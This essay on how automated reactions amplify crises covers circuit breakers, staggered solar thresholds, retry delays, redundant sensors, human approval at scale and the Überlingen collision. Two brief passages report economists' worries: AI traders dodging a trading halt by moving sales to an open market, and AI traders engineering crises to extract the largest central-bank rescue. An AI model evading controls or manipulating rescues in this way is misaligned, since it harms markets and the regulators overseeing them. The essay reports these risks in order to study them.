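Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market in which investors cannot adjust their holdings during a halt. As the price nears the threshold for a halt, fewer investors want to hold shares they might be unable to sell, so the price has to drop further to attract buyers. The rule thus makes a halt more likely. The researchers tested this on S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility rose at an increasing rate as the market approached a threshold (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). This fits the model but doesn't prove it,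 because a market that has fallen 6% is usually turbulent whether or not trading would halt at 7%.

Other researchers found no magnet effect. The WFE, the exchanges' trade association, reports that traders held back from aggressive selling just before the March 2020 halts. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found that trading slowed as prices neared the limits that trigger short automatic interruptions, whether or not the exchange disclosed those limits. Traders can't race towards a limit they don't know, so the matching results suggest that they weren't racing towards the disclosed limits either.

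March 2020 is a weak test of the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. On three of the four days, the index was down 7% within six minutes of opening (one second on 16 March) because the bad news had arrived overnight, which left too little time for a rush. The market slid for longer only on 18 March, when the halt came after about two hours. In the minutes before that halt, about as many shares were on offer at the best prices as in January for most stocks, which is evidence against a panic.

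China had a worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt when its main index of 300 shares moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached 5% at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed at 1:33, six minutes after reopening. On 7 January the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m., and the index reached 7% a minute after trading resumed, according to DW. The regulator suspended the rule that night, saying it had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

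What distinguishes the bad cases from the milder ones may be the room between the first halt and the next.

| Market | First halt | Next stage | Room between them, in points | After the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.2%, closed for the day | 2.7 | Reached the next stage 24 minutes after reopening |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7%, closed for the day | 2 | Reached it after six minutes, then after one |
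| United States, March 2020 | 7% | 13%, another 15 minutes | 6 | Never reached it in four halts |
| South Korea, 23 June 2026 | 8% | 15%, another 20 minutes | 7 | Fell to nearly 10% |

In 1997 and 2016 the second stage was close to the first and ended trading for the day, so traders had the strongest reason to sell quickly. Fear of closure may have sped up the selling, as American regulators suspected after 1997. But the bad news alone could also explain it, since a market that has just fallen 5% in half an hour can easily fall another two points on the same news. We cannot tell from the table which explanation is right, but either one is a reason to put the stages further apart.

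Chen also thinks that thresholds should fit a market's usual volatility, which is higher in China than in the United States. South Korea's record in 2026 supports this. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes stages at 8%, 15% and 20%, with a 20-minute halt and a ten-minute auction at each of the first two. The exchange had halted its main market only six times before 2026, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). In 2026 it did so at least eight times by 29 July, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), and again on 15 October. The halts had mixed results. On 9 March the fall eased afterwards, according to The Financial News (2026), but on 23 June selling continued as soon as trading resumed, according to DSIJ's *KOSPI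 Trading Halted for 20 Minutes*.

Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers* (2026) reports that on 15 October the exchange restricted program trading in both of its markets before halting them. The restrictions did not prevent the halts when foreign investors wanted to sell because of American inflation figures.

Exchanges can also pause one share at a time. American rules set a price band around each share's average over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. This would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. But on 24 August 2015 the exchanges paused 471 shares and funds almost 1,300 times, and traders struggled to value funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. Price limits on single shares can also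 interact with market-wide halts. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that in a small group of Chinese shares, the pull of the individual limits on prices grew sixfold as the index came within three points of a market-wide halt.

One proposal is to trigger trading halts by volatility instead of the price level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that this weakens the magnet effect, the tendency of prices to race towards the level that triggers a halt. Chen likewise wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading, and saw none in the data from March 2020. A volatility rule is harder to explain to the public, and it would not stop a large, orderly fall in a quiet market.

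Danielsson and Uthemann object that although halts have contained simple trading programs, an AI system might anticipate a halt and move its selling to a market that is still open. The minute in which futures kept trading in March 2020 would have allowed this. Nobody has yet tested the idea with AI traders and two linked markets.

### Spreading reactions out

A halt stops everyone together, and everyone starts again together. Staggering their actions can avoid both problems.

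In the mid-2000s, German grid rules required small solar systems to disconnect if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz (Hz). The grid in continental Europe normally runs at 50 Hz, and the frequency rises when power plants produce more than people use. The rule made sense while few homes had panels, because disconnecting them removed some surplus power. By 2011, so many homes had panels that more than 10,000 megawatts could disconnect at the same moment on a sunny day.

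Suppose a fault leaves the grid with 4,000 megawatts too much power, while its automatic reserves can adjust by 3,000 in either direction. By the time the frequency reaches 50.2 Hz, the reserves have cut 3,000 megawatts, leaving a surplus of 1,000. Then all the solar systems disconnect, removing 10,000 megawatts, and the grid is 9,000 short. The reserves can swing back by 6,000, from 3,000 below normal output to 3,000 above it. The grid is still 3,000 megawatts short, so the frequency falls until automatic systems cut off customers.

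If the thresholds are instead spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz, each rise of 0.01 Hz disconnects about 77 megawatts. The frequency rises by 0.13 Hz, the remaining 1,000 megawatts disconnect, and the grid settles at 50.33 Hz. The same systems now stabilise the grid, although each still switches off abruptly.

A switching error on 4 November 2006 showed that the danger was real. It split continental Europe's grid into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part briefly rose above 51 Hz. In 2012 the German government ordered grid operators to adjust about 300,000 existing solar systems so that they would not all switch off at the same frequency, at an estimated cost of €65 million to €175 million. New systems had to reduce their output gradually instead of switching off. Staggering the thresholds from the start would have cost almost nothing, but testing any single inverter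 would not have revealed the problem, because each one worked as intended.

Computers use random delays to spread out their requests to a server. Suppose 2,000 machines lose contact with a server that can answer 100 requests a second, and each retries every second. If refusing a request takes a tenth of the work of answering one, refusing 1,000 a second uses the server's whole capacity, so none of the 2,000 machines ever gets an answer. If each machine instead waits a random time of up to 40 seconds, about 50 requests arrive each second and all the machines reconnect within 40 seconds.

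Engineers usually combine random waiting with a rule that doubles a machine's longest possible wait each time its request fails. Unlike the relief agencies that sent too many oxygen cylinders, a machine following this rule doesn't need to know how many others are responding, because a crowded server causes more failures and each failure lengthens the machine's longest possible wait. Doubling works badly without randomness, since machines that fail together then retry together after one, two and four seconds. In a 2015 simulation by the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker, adding randomness cut the number of calls from 100 competing machines by more than half.

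Random waits suit AI agents that depend on the same model provider. Members of the AI Consortium, a group of firms and experts convened by the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that trouble could spread between firms within minutes of an outage at a shared provider (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Random waits would at least keep the recovery from causing a second outage. The drawback is that some requests are delayed for a long time, so a hospital's requests should not be subject to the same random waits as a shop's.

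Software companies stagger updates for a different reason, to learn from the first users. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. In the invented example of banks facing fast attackers, installing a patch immediately had an expected loss of 1 unit. Suppose the supplier instead sends the patch to a small group first and to the other banks two hours later, and the first group reveals nine in ten faults. The expected loss for a bank in the larger group is then about 0.18 units, with about 0.08 from two hours of exposure to attackers and 0.1 from the remaining faults.

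A bank in the first group still faces the full cost of 1 unit, so every bank would rather be in the second. Someone has to assign the turns, which is easier for a supplier than for competing banks. Staging also misses faults that appear only under unusual conditions. A defect that crashes one machine in 10,000 would cause only eight or nine crashes in a group of 85,000, which is easy to overlook. Microsoft's defective network fix caused no outage until heavy load exposed it months later.

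In financial markets, synchronising responses can sometimes damp reactions as staggering them does elsewhere. In a batch auction, an exchange collects all the orders that arrive within a short interval and matches them at a single price. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 contracts and, half a second later, buyers want 900. If every 100 contracts move the price one point, continuous trading takes it down ten points and back up nine. The drop may trigger programs that sell after a five-point fall. An auction covering the whole second moves the price down only one point, which does not trigger them. A short halt that ends in an auction has the same effect once, because orders build up and then trade together, as *Stock market circuit breakers* explains.

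The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent auctions in 2015 to end the race for speed among trading firms. They found that gaps between the price of S&P 500 futures and the fund tracking the same index typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same. Firms had spent heavily to be first without making prices much better for anyone else. The design is workable, since Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. But auctions held every second would not supply buyers in a sell-off that lasts ten minutes.

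Staggering also worked in Kohli's simulated market, and it can shorten queues in an evacuation. But it requires people to accept the order of turns. Unlike solar inverters and computers, a family told to leave last or a fund told to sell last has a reason to go early.

### A second opinion

Reactions to false signals should not happen at all, and the usual protection against them is an independent check. A sensor might, for instance, raise a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods and miss 5% of real events.

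| Arrangement | False alarms | Missed events |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 5% |
| Two sensors, either can raise the alarm | 2% | 0.25% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring two sensors to agree nearly doubles the misses, while adding a third reduces both misses and false alarms. These results assume that the sensors err independently. If a shared fault makes every sensor raise a false alarm in one period out of a thousand, no arrangement of them can bring the false alarm rate below 0.1%. A second sensor of a different type therefore protects better than several of the same type.

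The flight software on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, each time undoing the pilots' corrections, and 346 people died. Boeing then changed the software to compare two sensors, stay off if they disagreed, and act only once per event. Acting only once would have helped even with a false reading, because it limited how much the reaction could build up.

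Safety systems can depend on a single source too. Market-wide trading halts in the United States rely on one company's calculation of the S&P 500, and the MWCB Working Group recommended that an independent body calculate it separately.

Using different AI models is a weaker check than using different sensors, because the models learn from overlapping data. Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, is more hopeful. For his *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asked three chatbots to rewrite a nursery rhyme about a lamb and got clearly different versions. He takes this as a sign that differences in design and training make it harder for AI systems to move together. But models that phrase a poem differently can still agree that a share is overpriced, and Ross and colleagues found such agreement when they compared trading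 decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members saying in February that firms using different models can still suffer similar failures, because they share other suppliers and weak points.

### When a person has to approve

Human confirmation is the independent check that governments and companies promise most often. It works when the person has other evidence and enough time to use it. Brzezinski had such evidence in 1979, when further reports arrived.

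Human review of every decision quickly becomes difficult as the number of decisions grows. A person who spends 30 seconds on each decision can review 120 an hour. A group of AI agents making ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a firm would need 300 reviewers working without a break to check them all. Three people could check a random 1%, but the firm would learn of most mistakes after they had happened.

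More warnings don't help if nobody reads them. When a Citigroup trader entered a mistaken order in 2022, the screen displayed 711 warnings in a box that showed only the first 18 lines. The bank had human confirmation for the order, but in practice the trader could dismiss all the warnings with one click, without scrolling down.

Practitioners share Breeden's doubt that people can approve everything agents do. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reports that regulated firms see human approval failing as they use more AI. At the consortium's February meeting, members said that agents may act too quickly for the usual referral of problems upwards, and even for emergency shutdowns. Most of these people work for firms that would save money with fewer human checks, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

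A person can still decide in advance what an agent may do. Participants at the consortium's June meeting proposed keeping agents within clearly defined limits and testing systems in war games. A manager might let an agent trade up to $1 million an hour and require approval beyond that. The manager would then have to decide only when the agent tried to exceed the limit, even if it made 36,000 small trades an hour. Such a limit protects only against errors that show up in the quantity it caps. A hundred firms with sensible limits of $1 million an hour could still together sell $100 million in an hour.

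### Agreeing on opposite moves

Since the 1990s, airliners have carried units that query nearby aircraft for their height and estimate when the two aircraft will be closest. If they are too close, the unit tells its crew to climb or descend, usually less than 40 seconds before the possible collision, which leaves the pilots no time to consult anyone. Two crews choosing at random would pick the same direction half the time, so the units coordinate. If one has selected a climb, the other must select a descent. If both select the same direction at the same instant, the unit with the higher identification number switches.

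This coupling is very tight, since one aircraft's choice determines the other's within a second or so, but it makes flying safer because the units coordinate to take different actions.

On 1 July 2002 a DHL Boeing cargo aircraft and a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working at two screens that night, and maintenance had disabled part of the radar system and the main telephone lines.

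| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both units warn their crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | The units tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending. |

The Boeing's crew followed their collision-avoidance unit and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

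Either source of instructions would have kept the planes apart if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev would have passed below the Boeing on the controller's instructions and above it on the units'. The second set of instructions became dangerous because it reached only one crew. The controller did not know what the units had told the crews, and the crews' manuals differed on whether to follow the controller or the unit.

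Aviation authorities had already had a warning in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance unit. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, clarified that pilots must follow the unit even if a controller says otherwise. Later versions of the software can also reverse an instruction if they detect that both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

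The new rule requires trained pilots to follow a machine's advice over a person's, which would be automation bias if the machine were unreliable. Authorities could accept this risk because the unit has a narrow job and accurate data from the other aircraft. Petrov's similar instructions in 1983 were riskier because his system was new.

### Faster authorities

Danielsson and Uthemann want financial authorities to have something like these units. They propose that central banks build their own AI systems, or obtain them through partnerships with companies, and link them directly to the AI systems of banks and funds. A central bank could then ask how each firm would respond to a possible rescue, send the firms the combined total, and ask again until the answers stopped changing. The Bank of England's System-wide Exploratory Scenario was a slower version of this, with two rounds of questions.

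The comparison with aircraft breaks down because both crews want to avoid a collision, while a fund that plans to sell first gains by hiding it. Honest answers might also do harm. A central bank that told all firms how many of them planned to sell would supply the kind of accurate public signal that can make a run self-fulfilling in Danielsson and Uthemann's own model. The links would also be a new shared input, through which one error or one hacker could reach every firm.

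The other main proposal, emergency lending that starts automatically, could counter this. Central banks usually decide on rescues case by case, which may take too long if a run lasts minutes. A public promise to step in once prices fall by a set amount would also discourage traders from betting on larger falls.

Their model illustrates the size of the effect. In the version where an investor who stays gains or loses 1 unit, the critical resilience was 0.5. If emergency lending limits her loss to half a unit, a one-in-three chance of survival is enough to make her stay. The critical resilience falls to 0.33, so a system with a resilience of 0.4 now survives. Because this works by changing what investors expect, the central bank might never have to lend.

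In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual Jackson Hole conference, Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) explains why such a promise could backfire. He argues that AI agents may come to understand people much better than people understand them, and he warns in his slides that AI traders could engineer situations to get the largest possible rescue. Suppose a central bank promises to buy a bond at 90. Someone who buys it at 91 can lose at most one point but gains nine if it recovers to 100, so an AI trader would borrow heavily to make that bet. The promise makes each run less likely but encourages the borrowing that makes runs severe.

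Both papers recommend announcing rules in advance, but for different reasons. Danielsson and Uthemann want the authorities to act as fast as the market. Brunnermeier thinks they no longer can, and wants simple, blunt rules that don't depend on predicting AI traders. He also thinks deliberate vagueness about rescues will stop working because AI would see through it, and that only genuine randomness would keep traders uncertain. Neither paper tests its proposals, and Brunnermeier presents his as preparation for a bad scenario, not as a forecast.

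### Keeping a slower market

Brunnermeier's most unusual proposal, described in Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible*, is to divide markets into a fast one and a slow one that stays free of AI. Most trading would take place in the fast market, and the slow one might see little activity in normal times. In a crash that nobody understood, regulators could switch off the fast market and let essential trading move to the slow one. Keeping the slow market open would also keep people in practice at trading without AI.

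The slow market could handle only a small part of the fast market's trading. If it normally handled 2% of all trading and the fast market closed, 50 times its usual volume would arrive at once. Regulators would have to ration access, perhaps to companies that needed cash for wages. They would also have to keep AI out, but a trader can read an AI system's advice on another screen and type the order by hand. Rajan asks whether the real contest will be between people and AI or between teams that include both.

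Breeden has suggested a different last resort, a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. In the consortium's discussion, some members pointed out that switching off a system might also block payments that depend on it. Brunnermeier calls kill switches and circuit breakers "partly an illusion" and, in his slides, links the problem to dependence on AI. A bank can't switch its AI off for long if it no longer has staff who can do the job without it.

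A switch is useful only if the institution can work without whatever it turns off. Breeden also asks whether important firms should keep completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their main ones from bare machines, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme allows. Such backups are expensive and usually idle. They would help just as much against a bad software patch, so their value doesn't depend on forecasts about AI.

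### Act fast only on what can be reversed?

Many of these cases fit a rule of acting quickly on steps that can be undone and slowly on steps that cannot. In June 1980 American commanders had bomber crews start their engines within two minutes but did not launch missiles. Earthquake warning systems send alerts at once because people can go back indoors. Under this rule, AI handles the quick, reversible work, and people with time to think handle the rest.

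Avoiding irreversible actions fails as a rule when waiting is also irreversible. Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of being true, ignoring a true warning does 100 units of harm, and acting on a false one does 5. Acting then does 4.5 units of harm on average and waiting does 10, so acting is better. If the action can't be undone and taking it on a false warning does 50 units of harm, acting averages 45 and waiting is better. But if ignoring a true warning does 1,000 units of harm, waiting averages 100, and even the irreversible action is worth taking. A Patriot crew with a missile coming towards it is in this position, and so are two pilots half a minute from a collision.

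The rule can also fail when many follow it. A depositor who withdraws money can put it back the next day, and a solar plant can reconnect within minutes. Each step is easy for one actor to undo, but Silicon Valley Bank did not reopen, and Spain's grid took until the next morning to recover. Anyone applying the rule to an automated reaction should therefore ask how long it would take to undo if everyone did it in the same minute. When many machines share a setting, like the 50.2 Hz threshold, that question is more urgent than whether any one of them can switch back on.

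Undoing an action can also take longer than its harm takes to spread, as happened with Hawaii's false missile alert, even though correcting it required only sending a second message.

A fast, reversible step can make things worse if the diagnosis is wrong. By 1 August 2012, technicians at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. That day, old code on the eighth began sending a flood of unintended orders. Staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers, a step they could easily have reversed. All eight servers then ran the old code, and the orders multiplied. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes and could not take back the trades.
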